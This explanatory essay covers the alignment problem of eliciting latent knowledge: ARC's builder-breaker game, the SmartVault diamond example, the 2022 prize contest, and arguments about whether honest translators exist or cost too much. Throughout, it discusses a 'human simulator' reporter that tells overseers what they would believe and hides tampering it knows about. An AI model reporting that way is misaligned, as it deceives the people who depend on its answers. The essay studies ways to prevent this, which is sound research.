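# Whether an impossibility argument could end the search for a worst-case solution to eliciting latent knowledge

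## What is worst-case ELK, and what does it mean to patch a proposal?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts its trainers can't check. The knowledge is "latent" because the system has worked it out but it doesn't show in anything humans see. The standard formulation comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

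Since then, work on the problem has followed a cycle. Someone proposes a training method, and someone else describes a situation in which it would produce a system that gives false answers despite knowing the truth. The proposer patches the method to cover that situation, and then a new situation breaks the patched version. No proposal has yet survived this cycle. There is also one formal impossibility result. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training on feedback can't guarantee an honest system if the training depends only on how the system behaves. Many of the attempted patches also depend on what happens inside the system, so it is still open whether some argument could show that every patch must fail.

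### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

Christiano and colleagues use a toy case in which a building called the SmartVault holds a diamond. Its sensors and actuators can stop even a sophisticated burglar when used in the right combination, but the combinations are too complicated for the owner to work out, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. Humans rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for an action sequence whose predicted footage would be rated well.

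A plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that swaps it for a fake can produce the same camera footage and therefore get the same rating. More cameras help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. Clever enough plans might get past any number of sensors, so an owner who relied on them might have to keep adding more to keep up with her own security system.

Yet the predictor must have taken the swap into account to forecast correctly what the camera would show. So something in its internal state represents the fact that the diamond on camera is a fake. (What it takes for such a state to count as knowledge is a hard question, and the 2021 report offers only informal criteria.) ELK is the problem of getting that fact out using a reporter, a second model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers human questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

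The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that humans can answer themselves. A weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is crude and easy to spot. People label what happened and train the reporter to match the labels. These cases are the easy set. The hope is that a reporter that gets the easy set right will also be right when a stronger AI tampers in ways that nobody would notice.

To show how that hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor makes its forecasts with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, you can calculate probabilities for the rest. They assume that humans think with a Bayes net too, but one with different variables. The predictor's net might have one variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The human net might have a single variable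 for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Such a difference between two sets of concepts is called an ontology mismatch. This one is mild, and the translation is easy to write down. It searches the points for the diamond, then checks which of the human options covers that location.

A direct translator is a reporter that answers according to what the predictor's state represents about the world. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a human would conclude on seeing them. Given flawless footage of a fake diamond, it answers that the diamond is safe.

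These two reporters are indistinguishable on the easy set. The labelled cases are those where humans can tell what happened, so what a human would believe is also true. Both reporters therefore give the same answers and get the same loss, the error score that training reduces. Any labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it repeats them while the direct translator is penalised for giving the correct answer.

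### The builder, the breaker and the worst case

Christiano and colleagues turned this style of argument into a game between a builder, who proposes methods, and a breaker, who describes how they might fail. A round goes as follows.

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case: how the predictor works inside, and how the humans who label the data think.
3. The builder says which reporter the method ought to produce in that case.
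4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could produce instead.

The builder may then contest the story by asking for more detail and looking for a contradiction. If there is one, the breaker has to find another test case; otherwise, the builder needs another method.

Training on the easy set fails because it can produce the human simulator, so the builder tries to get better labels. In the new proposal, one person operates the vault and tries to fool an onlooker, and the operator writes the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a human could think of. The operator knows which one the plan exploits, while the onlooker checks a few others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the onlooker now gets some labels wrong, so the old counterexample no longer works. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates an onlooker who checks all hundred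 flaws. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it still misses tampering that relies on physics no human knows.

The game is hard for builders because it uses a worst-case standard: a method fails if the breaker can tell one coherent story in which it yields a dishonest reporter, however unlikely that story is. Nobody expects a real neural network to be a tidy Bayes net, but a predictor that worked like one is logically and physically possible, so a method that fails for it has failed. Christiano and colleagues use this standard partly because they worry that a method that works on AI systems of about human ability may stop working soon after systems pass that level, with too little time left to find another.

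Paul Christiano had argued earlier, in *My research methodology* (2021), that focusing on the worst case is also convenient. Thinking up one failure story is often quicker than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice, and a method that survives every story doesn't depend on guesses about what future AI will look like. He granted that this standard might turn out to be impossible to meet.

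A builder has to keep the method competitive, meaning it can use only a little more computation than training the predictor alone. A breaker has to describe an unambiguous failure, where the question is simple and about something concrete, the system understands it, and the answer is plainly wrong even though the system's forecasts depend on the truth.

Breakers also have to patch their stories. In *My research methodology*, Christiano offers a counterexample to one family of methods, a story in which an AI system models the whole world at the level of atoms. He then found that the story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. He revised it so that the system reasons about parts of the world more roughly, but still in terms alien to humans, and the original difficulty came back.

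The game can end with either a method for which nobody can find a counterexample, or a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible. Christiano counts a general story about why the task is impossible as a second "victory condition" for his work, so an impossibility argument was one of the game's intended outcomes from the start.

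### Penalties on the reporter

Cleverer labels kept losing, and Christiano and colleagues came to believe that labels alone wouldn't be enough. The other place to intervene is the loss itself. A reporter penalty, also called a regulariser, is a term added to the loss to make human simulators score worse than direct translators. Training then minimises a sum:

total loss = loss on the labelled questions + penalty

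If the labels contain no errors, the first term is the same for both reporters, so only the penalty determines which one training favours. The penalty can depend on properties that the labels don't reflect, such as how complicated the reporter is, how long it runs, or which parts of the predictor's state it reads.

Penalizing complexity looks as if it should favour the direct translator, which needs only a sort of dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how a human reasons. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator stays the same size because the humans haven't changed, but the dictionary grows with the predictor, with no obvious upper limit, and at some size it becomes more complex than the simulator.

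### The contest of 2022

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to anyone. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training method that forced the breaker to produce a new counterexample, even if the method didn't solve the problem. To make "new" precise, ARC listed nine features of its existing counterexamples. For example, the predictor's net is arbitrarily large but has a short description, the predictor computes what a human will believe before it computes what is true, and tampering can be so thorough that no later action could expose it. A proposal had to work in a world with all nine features, or come with an argument that some of them were impossible or couldn't occur together.

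The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in an early round and gave a total of $70,000 to eight of them. Its *ELK prize results* gives the final count as 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the $50,000 that ARC had offered for an idea that was new to it and either sufficiently promising or sufficiently hard to break.

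About one proposal in six got past every counterexample on the list. ARC then described a new counterexample for each family of winning proposals, though some were weaker than others. For instance, ARC wasn't sure that the bad reporter it used against proposals to compress the predictor's state was computationally feasible. ARC also both came up with the counterexamples and judged whether they worked, and it admitted to making many fuzzy judgment calls. The contest is therefore good evidence that the known counterexamples could be patched around, but weaker evidence about whether the new ones were fatal.

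### One chain of repairs, from start to finish

Sam Marks won one of the prizes for a proposal about how abruptly a reporter's answers change. For example, a robber might steal the diamond behind a screen that shows the camera a film of the room with the diamond still in it. If the screen takes a second to go up, the camera records it moving. Over a series of attempts, the robber could raise the screen in 1 second, 0.5 seconds, 0.25 seconds and so on. The tenth attempt would take about two thousandths of a second, and we can suppose it is the first in which the whole movement fits between two frames of the video.

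The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same physical event, and a direct translator gives almost the same answers about both. A human simulator answers that the diamond is gone for attempts one to nine, then answers that it is there for attempt ten.

ARC suggests a mathematical reason for the switch. The camera maps states of the world to observations, and a human simulator in effect runs that mapping backwards. A mapping can be continuous, meaning that nearby inputs give nearby outputs, while its inverse is not. For example, bending a straight wire into a ring so that its ends meet keeps nearby points close together, but straightening it again moves the touching ends far apart.

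The proposed penalty discourages such jumps. It raises the loss when the reporter's answers about two situations are far apart even though the predictor's activations (the numbers that make up its internal state) are close together. One version uses only questions whose answers humans expect to vary smoothly, such as where an object is and which way it faces. In the screen example, this favours the right reporter. It may also help with one of the nine listed features, tampering that doesn't resemble any detectable tampering in any way a human could grasp, because the penalty compares states of the predictor and no human has to see the resemblance.

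All of this assumes that when two activations are close, the situations they represent are close too. ARC's counterexample is a predictor for which that is false. Suppose the predictor represents the situation as a list of sentences. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The diamond is not on the pedestal" differ by one word, so the predictor's state barely changes between them even though the situations are very different. A direct translator, which reports honestly, has to reverse its answer across that small change, so it is penalized. A human simulator bases its answer only on the predicted footage, which is the same in both cases if a screen hides the pedestal, so its answer doesn't change and it avoids the penalty.

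The natural repair is to change the predictor so that it learns a "more continuous" representation. This requires a test of continuity, and ARC considers two. The first is whether the observations vary continuously with the predictor's state, and the second is whether the state evolves continuously through time.

ARC doubts that such a representation exists in general, but its more direct objection is that the tests can penalize good representations. A ball's position and momentum are about as smooth a description as possible, yet a gradual change in momentum can lead to an abrupt change in where the ball is a few seconds later. A ball rolling up towards the top of a ridge will roll back if it is slightly too slow, but go over and down the far side if it is slightly faster. The later position may still be a continuous function of the momentum, just an extremely steep one. But a penalty has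 to measure steepness, so it can score a good description of the ball as badly as the list of sentences.

At this point ARC reported that it had neither seen nor found a formal notion of continuity that avoids these problems, or even one on which the direct translator is more continuous than the human simulator. In both counterexamples, the truth changes sharply between neighbouring states, so a penalty on sharp changes falls on whichever reporter tracks the truth. If every possible measure of closeness had this defect, no penalty on discontinuity would work. ARC didn't argue that every measure must have it, and even if every measure did, penalties based on something other than continuity would not be ruled out. Before the contest, when several proposals had already been broken, Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at perhaps 50%. Do failures like these show that the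 next repair will fail too?

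## Can a predictor know something that no translator could express?

The broadest reason to expect the next repair to fail is that some predictors may have no direct translator. Any reporter penalty can only rank reporters that exist. If none of them is a direct translator, training will produce something else, perhaps the human simulator. Under the worst-case standard, one such predictor would be enough to make every possible penalty fail.

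The premise isn't far-fetched. Christiano and colleagues picture the direct translator as a set of functions from the predictor's variables to the human ones, but they admit in a footnote that they can't say precisely what these functions should do or even why they should exist. They have only an intuition that the predictor's net makes good forecasts because it somehow corresponds to reality, and that the human net does too, so a translator could go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human net.

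They also describe a case where this approach seems to fail. One proposal in their report is to search for the changes to the human net that would make its predictions most accurate, and have people adopt them. But the most accurate net may have no variables for familiar things like diamonds and robbers, in which case it is unclear what a translator would read to find out whether the diamond is in the vault.

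### When a translator exists

It doesn't need a diamond variable. Let w be a possible world, meaning one complete way that things could turn out in and around the vault. Let z(w) be the predictor's internal state in that world, and let h(w) be the true answer to the owner's question, yes or no. For now, ignore how complicated a reporter is and how anyone would find it. In this bare sense, a direct translator is any function f that turns the state into the right answer:

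f(z(w)) = h(w) for every world w

Such a function exists exactly when all worlds that share a state also share an answer. If two worlds share a state but differ in their answer, any function of the state gives the same output in both, so it is wrong in at least one. If the condition holds, we can define f by assigning to each state the answer its worlds share.

So if there is no translator in this sense, the predictor must be in the same state in two worlds, one where the diamond is in the vault and one where it is gone. Such a predictor doesn't know whether the diamond is in the vault, so there is no latent knowledge on this point to elicit. Friedl and colleagues likewise describe ELK as training an agent to report its beliefs honestly, which presupposes that it has a belief to report.

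Here is an example with four equally likely worlds. The diamond is either in the vault or gone, and a screen playing a film of the diamond is either up or down. The camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or the screen is up.

| World | Diamond in the vault? | Screen up? | Camera shows a diamond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | No |

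Suppose a predictor stores only the camera reading. It is in the same state in worlds A, B and C, but the diamond is there only in A and B. The most accurate reporter answers "yes" in that state and "no" in the other, which is right in A, B and D but wrong in C. The highest accuracy any reporter can reach is the sum, over the predictor's states, of each state's probability times the probability of the likelier answer in that state. Here that is (3/4 × 2/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 3/4.

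If a predictor stores both whether the diamond is there and whether the screen is up, its state is different in each of the four worlds, so a reporter can be right in all of them.

The human simulator uses only the camera reading, so it is right in three worlds out of four whichever predictor it reads. With the predictor that stores both facts, the direct translator is more accurate than the simulator, so a better reporter exists for a penalty to select. With the camera-only predictor, the simulator is as accurate as any reporter can be. The nonexistence argument's conclusion that no penalty could improve on the simulator is true in this case, but only because the predictor stores nothing beyond the camera reading.

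A reporter for the camera-only predictor can answer that the diamond is there with probability two-thirds, rather than claim certainty. If we allow probabilities as answers, every state has a best answer, which is the probability of "yes" given that state. The predictor's ignorance makes that answer less certain but doesn't eliminate it.

Whether a translator exists also depends on the question. Suppose a third predictor stores the camera reading and whether the screen is up. Its state is the same in worlds B and C, so a reporter still can't be right more than three times in four about the diamond's location, but it can be right every time about the screen. An owner who learned that a plan would put a screen in front of her camera would probably reject the plan without knowing what was behind the screen.

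### What a predictor has to keep track of

A predictor computes its forecast from its state, so if its state is the same in world B and world C, its forecast is too. That forecast can still be accurate in both worlds if they lead to the same footage. But Christiano and colleagues mention a robber whose fake screen rips after he has gone. Suppose any screen has a one in ten chance of ripping. If the diamond is behind it, the later footage is certain to show a diamond. If the diamond is gone, the footage has a one in ten chance of showing an empty pedestal. A predictor that gives the right odds in both worlds must therefore be in a different state in each, even when the screen holds, so a translator exists that can tell the two worlds apart.

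If there is no chance that the theft will ever show, the predictor can forecast accurately without distinguishing these worlds. The natural abstraction framework rests on the hypothesis that the things humans recognize are summaries that a predictor will use too. But the essay *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* warns that an efficient predictor may compute only what it needs for the video and never work out what happens off screen. The essay suggests using what the predictor has learned about how objects move in general to simulate where the diamond would end up. This would produce an answer that the predictor had never computed, but the mathematics for doing it was still unfinished.

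A breaker probably couldn't win with a fact that the predictor never computed. Christiano and colleagues list several informal signs that a system knew better than it answered. For example, the fact has observable effects, some feature of the system's computation is robustly correlated with it, and this correlation helps the system get a low loss. A theft that leaves no trace in the footage or the computation shows none of these signs.

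This makes perfect concealment, a feature on ARC's contest list, hard for breakers to use. The better the tampering hides the theft, the less the predictor needs to track it, and the harder it is to argue that the predictor knew. The breaker can still point to intermediate effects. For instance, the predictor might have to track the robber's movements around the room to forecast exactly when the screen will go up.

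The vault's owner loses her diamond whether or not the predictor knew about it. *Is ELK enough?* considers cases where the diamond's position is unambiguous and the plan contains all the information needed to work it out. Even then, with some reasonable predictor designs, the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" would be "yes" wherever the diamond was. If so, a perfect direct translator wouldn't be enough to protect her. That is a reason to doubt how useful a solution to ELK would be, but it doesn't show that there is no solution.

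### Three ways to have no translator

These cases also show that a translator can exist, in the bare sense, even if the predictor has worked out nothing about the diamond. The predictor receives the plan as an input. If we count its inputs as part of its state, and the plan determines where the diamond ends up, then the state determines it too. So there is a function from the state to the answer, but that function would itself have to work out from the plan where the diamond ends up.

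Similarly, if each ciphertext can stand for only one message, a function from ciphertexts to messages exists, but it might be infeasible to compute. Someone who claims that a predictor has no translator may mean that the translator would take too many resources to find or run, which is a different claim and needs its own argument.

The derivation also assumed that the question has a true answer in every world. Without that assumption, there is one more way for a translator to be missing. So a claim that a predictor has no translator has to mean one of the following:

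- The predictor's state doesn't settle the answer, so the predictor doesn't know it.
- The state settles the answer, but translation is too costly.
- The question has no definite answer once we describe the world in the predictor's terms.

If the question has an answer in every world, then either two worlds with different answers put the predictor in the same state, or some function maps the predictor's state to the correct answer. If such a function exists, the only remaining objection is that we can't find it or that it takes too much computation to use.

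### Strange concepts

The list may seem to omit the most worrying possibility, that the predictor's concepts are too alien. Christiano and colleagues discuss several kinds of ontology mismatch that might fit this description. In the textbook kind, humans model the world in terms of solid objects while the AI system models it in terms of atoms, or humans use today's particle physics while the system uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but don't consider it very likely.

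The system might instead forecast events using high-level principles about memes and sociology that don't mention what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the system's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours and we might not even recognize them as concepts. Their example is large language models, which contain some internal structures that people can recognize and many that they can't.

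But a predictor that knows the answer has a translator even if its concepts are alien to ours. Suppose a predictor reasons about memes. If its state differs between worlds where a particular person is alive and worlds where she is dead, then a function from its state to the answer exists, however bizarre that function is. If its state doesn't differ, the predictor doesn't know whether she is alive. The same is true of a predictor that reasons about atoms or strings, or one whose reasoning is a messy tangle. A mismatch between its concepts and ours can make the translation enormously long, and can make it more likely that the predictor never tracked the fact we care about.

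An appendix to the 2021 report gives an example of a mismatch where the predictor and the humans have no concepts in common, but the translator is easy to describe. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor reasons about possible histories of every cell. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, one of which takes up five cells and moves diagonally. To find the probability that such an object is at a certain place and time, the translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object, then adds together the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. If the objects are very large, the lookup table might have to be too, which would increase the resources the translator needs but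 wouldn't make it impossible.

The concepts we need for ELK may also be among those less likely to become alien. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes concepts of perceptible things, such as tables, dogs and diamonds, from theoretical concepts, such as those of physics. It predicts that advanced AI systems' theoretical concepts will probably become alien, since humans keep replacing their own with better ones. Physics has changed completely since ancient Greece, but our concept of a dog hasn't changed much. There may be no better way to decide what counts as a dog than by the features humans already use.

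This is informed speculation rather than an experimental result. It applies only to a system that has already learned to pick out the same things as the human concept, so it doesn't rule out a predictor that never learned about dogs. Still, "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is a question about a perceptible thing.

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can't make sense of a set of concepts that is wholly untranslatable into ours. A rival scheme would have to be largely true yet impossible to translate, but Davidson thought we can't understand what it is for sentences in another language to be true without the idea of translating them. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and to state that condition in English we have to translate the German. Without any prospect of translation, we have no grounds for calling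 the scheme true, or for calling it a scheme at all. Davidson wasn't writing about predictors, but there is a similar difficulty in claiming that a predictor knows the diamond is gone and that no translator could express this. To make that claim, you have to match something in the predictor with the words "the diamond is gone", which is already a bit of translation. The comparison doesn't help much beyond this point, because Davidson's argument puts no limit on how long a translation might be. He also held that interpreting someone requires charity, which means reading them so that most of their beliefs are true by our own lights. Training a reporter to agree with human labels is a rather similar policy, and on the easy set the human simulator satisfies it just as well as the direct translator.

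### Questions without a definite answer

Suppose a robber gets into the vault and grinds the diamond to dust on the floor. Is the diamond still in the vault? The question had always seemed clear to the owner, who had never considered this case. A predictor that models the world as atoms might know where every carbon atom from the diamond is, and that all of them are still in the vault, without that answering the owner's question.

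We could build one reporter that checks whether those atoms are in the vault, and another that checks whether the vault contains a crystal of the right size and shape. The first answers "yes" and the second answers "no". They agree whenever the diamond is whole, so if all the labels come from such cases, both fit the training data perfectly. Studying the predictor more closely wouldn't tell us which is right, because the predictor already has every relevant fact. The owner's concept of a diamond never had to cover this case, so h(w), in the notation used earlier, has no value here.

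No reporter can give the correct answer to a question that doesn't have one, but failing to do so isn't dishonest. A reporter could also explain that the diamond is now dust on the floor, which is true and tells the owner what she wants to know. The vagueness doesn't affect other questions, such as whether there is a whole diamond on the pedestal. If a screen is showing the camera an intact diamond, a reporter that says the footage shows what is really in the room is wrong, whatever we call the dust.

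Christiano and colleagues designed their game to exclude cases like the dust. A breaker needs an unambiguous failure, so a robber who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake makes a good counterexample, while someone who replaces the stone's atoms with fresh carbon, one at a time over many years, is too ambiguous a case. They call this restricted problem "narrow" ELK and work through several borderline cases to show what it requires.

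In one of these, the AI system models the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The system's model has no chair that persists through time, but it should still answer "yes", because the human idea of a persisting chair explains why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If someone had secretly swapped the chair for an identical one in between, it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. That answer would still be wrong if they had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, though it would then be less clear whether it was the same chair.

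In another case, the human concept is mistaken. The system knows that viruses cause flu, but the people asking the questions believe in miasma (bad air). If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is the only explanation these people have for the pattern, Christiano and colleagues would want the system to answer that miasma was present, because something real is producing the pattern. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests, they would want it to answer that miasma was not the cause. But they regard the boundaries here as fuzzy and wouldn't accept miasma as a convincing counterexample to a proposed solution. Deciding what the right answer would be is a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

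We can handle most of these cases by asking why something looks as it does rather than what it is. If an AI system assembles a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result is "really" a strawberry, but it clearly didn't grow on a strawberry plant. If someone presents a suspicious plant, we can ask where that came from, and keep going back until we reach a plant that existed before the system did anything strange. Similarly, a reporter for the vault has to distinguish the ordinary history behind the footage, in which a diamond sat in front of a working camera, from all the unusual histories that would produce the same footage.

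A sceptic could object that this makes the problem easier by definition, because no impossibility argument could succeed if builders can dismiss every hard case as ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues reply that the narrow version may be enough for safety. If it ever becomes unclear whether the people in a predicted future are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so the owner can reject that plan without first settling the philosophical question. The reporter must still avoid confident reassurance in borderline cases, since a powerful search for plans might well find them. Builders also can't dismiss the cases that started the problem, such as a fake diamond in front of the camera, because those aren't ambiguous.

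The restriction leaves out some things that matter. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he answers "7" because tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards it. Humans have no explanation for his choice beyond chance, so narrow ELK allows the system to answer "randomness". If the machines instead take over the part of his brain that recalls facts and make him answer "Paris" when she asks for the capital of France, "he learned it in school" would be plainly wrong as an explanation.

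But nudges of the first kind could matter a great deal if someone used them to change what people value. Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow ELK generally wouldn't detect such subtle manipulation, and they hope to deal with it by other means. To detect it directly, a reporter would have to answer questions such as whether the person "wouldn't approve of" an influence, and in some cases such questions may well have no definite answer. An impossibility argument based on vague questions could therefore succeed against a more ambitious version of ELK without applying to the narrow version.

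## Could a translator exist but cost too much to find or run?

A translator is no use to the vault's owner if it takes a thousand years to answer or if nobody could ever find it. Christiano and colleagues rule out both cases by limiting the computation used in training and requiring the finished system to run in about the same time as the original. A sceptic could therefore prove impossibility by describing a predictor whose every translator breaks one of these limits, even if such translators exist.

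Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made an argument of this kind in March 2022. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even if the direct translator is arbitrarily complex, and Demski argued that ELK is intractable if we take this assumption at face value. He didn't explain why. In July 2022, Rubi Hudson drew together the arguments of Demski and another researcher, Leo Gao, and guessed at Demski's reason: any training process searches only over models up to some level of complexity, so it can't produce a translator above that level. A rough translator might be simpler than a perfect one, so Hudson also assumes that every good enough approximation is arbitrarily complex.

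Demski concluded that a solution to ELK has to come with an argument that correct translations can't be too complex, not that ELK is hopeless. A search for a translator usually has to run the candidates to compare them, so anyone who proves that the search finishes in a reasonable time has more or less proved that the translator it finds can be run in a reasonable time too, at least on the training data. If translation can be arbitrarily complex, he thought we would have to ask for less than ELK currently requires.

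One reader of Demski's essay suggested a more relaxed standard, on which a method counts as a solution if it would finish eventually. We already apply this standard to Bayes nets, where algorithms that calculate the exact probabilities count as solutions even though the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. But this standard drops the limits on computation, and the owner needs her answer before she chooses a plan.

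### How complex is "arbitrarily complex"?

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the worry with a predictor that models the world in terms of low-level physics and a person who asks how many people are in the room. The translation is fairly simple if the predictor's model uses rigid bodies, but it gets more complicated as the model moves to molecules, then atoms, then fields. They grant that the physical world's finite complexity limits how far this example can go, but they suspect that other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

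In the comments on Demski's essay, Christiano explained that "arbitrarily complex" didn't mean arbitrarily complex compared with the predictor. A translator might always be 0.1% as complex as its predictor. A predictor that takes a trillion steps would then have a translator that takes a billion, and a predictor a thousand times bigger would have one that takes a trillion. The translator's size has no fixed limit, but running it never adds more than 0.1% to the computation. The argument that a translator could take too much computation works only if the translator grows faster than the predictor. If the translator's steps were the square of the predictor's, a predictor that took a million steps would need a translator that took a trillion.

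There is some reason to expect slower growth than that. When Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing slow reporters, they noted that the predictor has already done the hard work of inferring what is going on, so a direct translator may be able to reuse the results, while a human simulator has to start again from the footage. They didn't think this was enough to make the penalty work. If the predictor's net has 10 trillion nodes and an answer depends on a large share of them, just reading those nodes takes a lot of computation, while the computation the human simulator needs may not grow with the predictor.

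That is a problem for the penalty, which only works if the direct translator is faster than the human simulator. It is less of a problem for the existence of a translator that is practical to run. The predictor already had to compute all those nodes, so reading each of them once should take no more compute than running the predictor did. The translator becomes impractical only if it needs much more compute than it takes to look up the values and combine them.

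### What the predictor has to know

Translation takes more or less work depending on which facts the reporter has to report. Demski considers three standards for what a predictor knows and numbers them from level 3, the hardest, down to level 1.

At level 3, the predictor knows anything we could infer from its internal activity. If it has worked out how a long line of dominoes is arranged, the reporter has to be able to tell us which ones will fall, even if the predictor never worked that out. A reporter that knows too much is fine for the owner. But to detect everything that correlates with the predictor's activity, the reporter might need extremely detailed simulations of the world, which Demski considers intractable.

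Level 2 covers only what someone could feasibly work out from the predictor's activity and then use. Demski imagines owning a book that explains a very fast way to sort lists. If you ask him to speed up a program that includes a sorting step, he can look up the method and use it, so in a practical sense he knows how to do it. If his copy of the book is encrypted, it contains the same information, but he can't use it and has to try something else.

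At level 1, the predictor also has to know what it knows. Demski's example is a person who believes that water is made of tiny demons, but whose predictions about water all agree with ordinary chemistry. In a sense this person knows the chemistry, since someone with a very similar mind could explain it to you, but they don't know that they know it. Demski suggests that deceiving people requires this further kind of knowledge, because a deceiver has to know that it could have told the truth. A method that dealt only with level 1 might therefore prevent deception without solving the harder versions of ELK. He also hoped that focusing on level 1 would limit how hard it is to find a translator, but he had no formal definition.

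### L-knowledge

Demski did offer a provisional definition for level 2, which he called L-knowledge. It concerns programs that read a trace of everything the predictor computed in some situation. Each program outputs two bits. The first is a flag that shows whether the program can settle the question in this situation, and the second is its answer, which has to be right whenever the flag is on. Let K be the program's length and T its running time. The answer is L-known in a situation if there is a program with its flag on there and

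K + log T < L

Hudson gives the example of a program of length 6 that takes 8 units of time to determine whether there is a screen in front of the camera. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, so the total is 6 + 3 = 9. Hudson calls this 9-knowledge, though Demski's definition uses "less than", so L must strictly be slightly more than 9. If the program took 16 units of time, the total would be 10, so doubling the running time adds as much to the total as making the program one unit longer. If a shorter or faster program does the same job, the answer is also known at a lower level.

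The flag is there because the predictor may know something in one situation and not in another. For example, it might lose track of the diamond whenever the lights go out. Without the flag, a program would have to find the diamond in the dark too, so the predictor wouldn't count as knowing where the diamond was even with the lights on. Asking only for a program that is right in the situation at hand wouldn't fix this, because either the very short program that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" would be right.

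Demski noticed that his definition still allows a version of this trick. We can write a program that turns its flag on in exactly one situation and gives the right answer there. The program has to be long enough to pick out that situation, so the trick doesn't work when L is very low. But for any fact and any situation, there is some L at which the fact counts as known.

He didn't think this mattered much for safety, since a reporter that tells the owner a truth the predictor didn't know doesn't harm her. That defence works only if the definition includes everything the predictor knows, and Demski wasn't sure it does. The definition requires perfection, so a program that is right in 95% of the cases where its flag is on doesn't count. He mentioned a looser version that could accept a set percentage of correct answers, but didn't develop it.

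Demski was also concerned about facts that an AI system uses to make plans. Suppose the vault's AI system finds a way to eject the diamond into space while every sensor reads normal. The plan relies on facts the owner doesn't know, and if those facts had been different, the system would have acted differently. He conjectured, but didn't prove, that any fact a plan depends on in this way is L-known for some fairly low L. This would be reassuring, since a reporter that revealed all such L-knowledge would expose the plan.

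### Christiano's bound

Christiano replied with a narrower idea of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues add three signs to the informal ones described earlier: the system understands how people talk about the subject, the right and wrong answers are far apart, and the system did better on this particular input because it was responding to the truth. The last sign means that its output gets a much lower loss in the real world than it would have if the wrong answer had been right. They don't claim that any of these signs is necessary for knowledge.

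In the comments, Christiano put the idea more briefly. A predictor knows a fact if it behaves differently depending on that fact in order to get a lower loss. He acknowledged that this isn't well defined, and called it the main way in which ELK itself isn't. But if knowledge has to be something that the predictor uses, he saw some hope for a bound:

complexity of translator ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor that uses the fact + a term for the human's model

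Hudson's reasoning is that, in the worst case, the reporter could recreate the whole predictor and so have all of the predictor's knowledge. It would then need only a model of how humans think to interpret their questions, and this model doesn't grow when the predictor does. If so, the predictor and translator together would take perhaps twice as much computation as the predictor alone. That may be more than the "similar amount" Christiano and colleagues ask for, but the ratio wouldn't rise as predictors got bigger.

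This isn't a proof, and encryption shows how it could fail. Suppose one of the vault's monitors displays an encrypted message, and the predictor forecasts the display correctly. Different messages produce different displays, so the forecast depends on the message, and an accurate forecast lowers the loss. If that counted as knowing the message, the bound would be false, because the predictor only has to copy symbols while the translator has to break a cipher.

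The natural response is that the predictor knows the symbols but not the message. If so, using a fact has to mean more than behaving in a way that varies with it. Christiano's short definition doesn't specify what else is required, and the bound can't be proved until that is specified. Still, a cipher is a poor counterexample to ELK, since hardly anyone would say that the predictor had read the message.

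### What happens behind the screen

Hudson thought the definition was too narrow to be useful. Suppose the predictor represents where the diamond is and where the walls of the vault are. We would like to say it knows whether the diamond is in the vault, but it may never have combined these facts, so the reporter has to do a further calculation. There is no limit to how complex these calculations can get or how many someone might ask for.

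The screen in front of the camera raises a more damaging objection. Once the predictor predicts that the screen will go up, nothing behind it affects the footage or, therefore, the loss. On Christiano's definition, the predictor doesn't know what happens to the diamond there, even if it represents it. But this is the kind of fact that ELK is supposed to elicit. Hudson argues that if we broaden the definition to include it, we lose the reason for thinking that translation takes limited resources.

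The objection doesn't apply if the screen might rip later, so assume that nothing behind it will ever be visible. The predictor might still represent the diamond's position, perhaps because it tracks every object the same way whether or not the camera can see it. Hudson is right that Christiano's definition gives the wrong result here. But the translator takes little compute to find and run, because it can read the position the same way it did before the screen went up.

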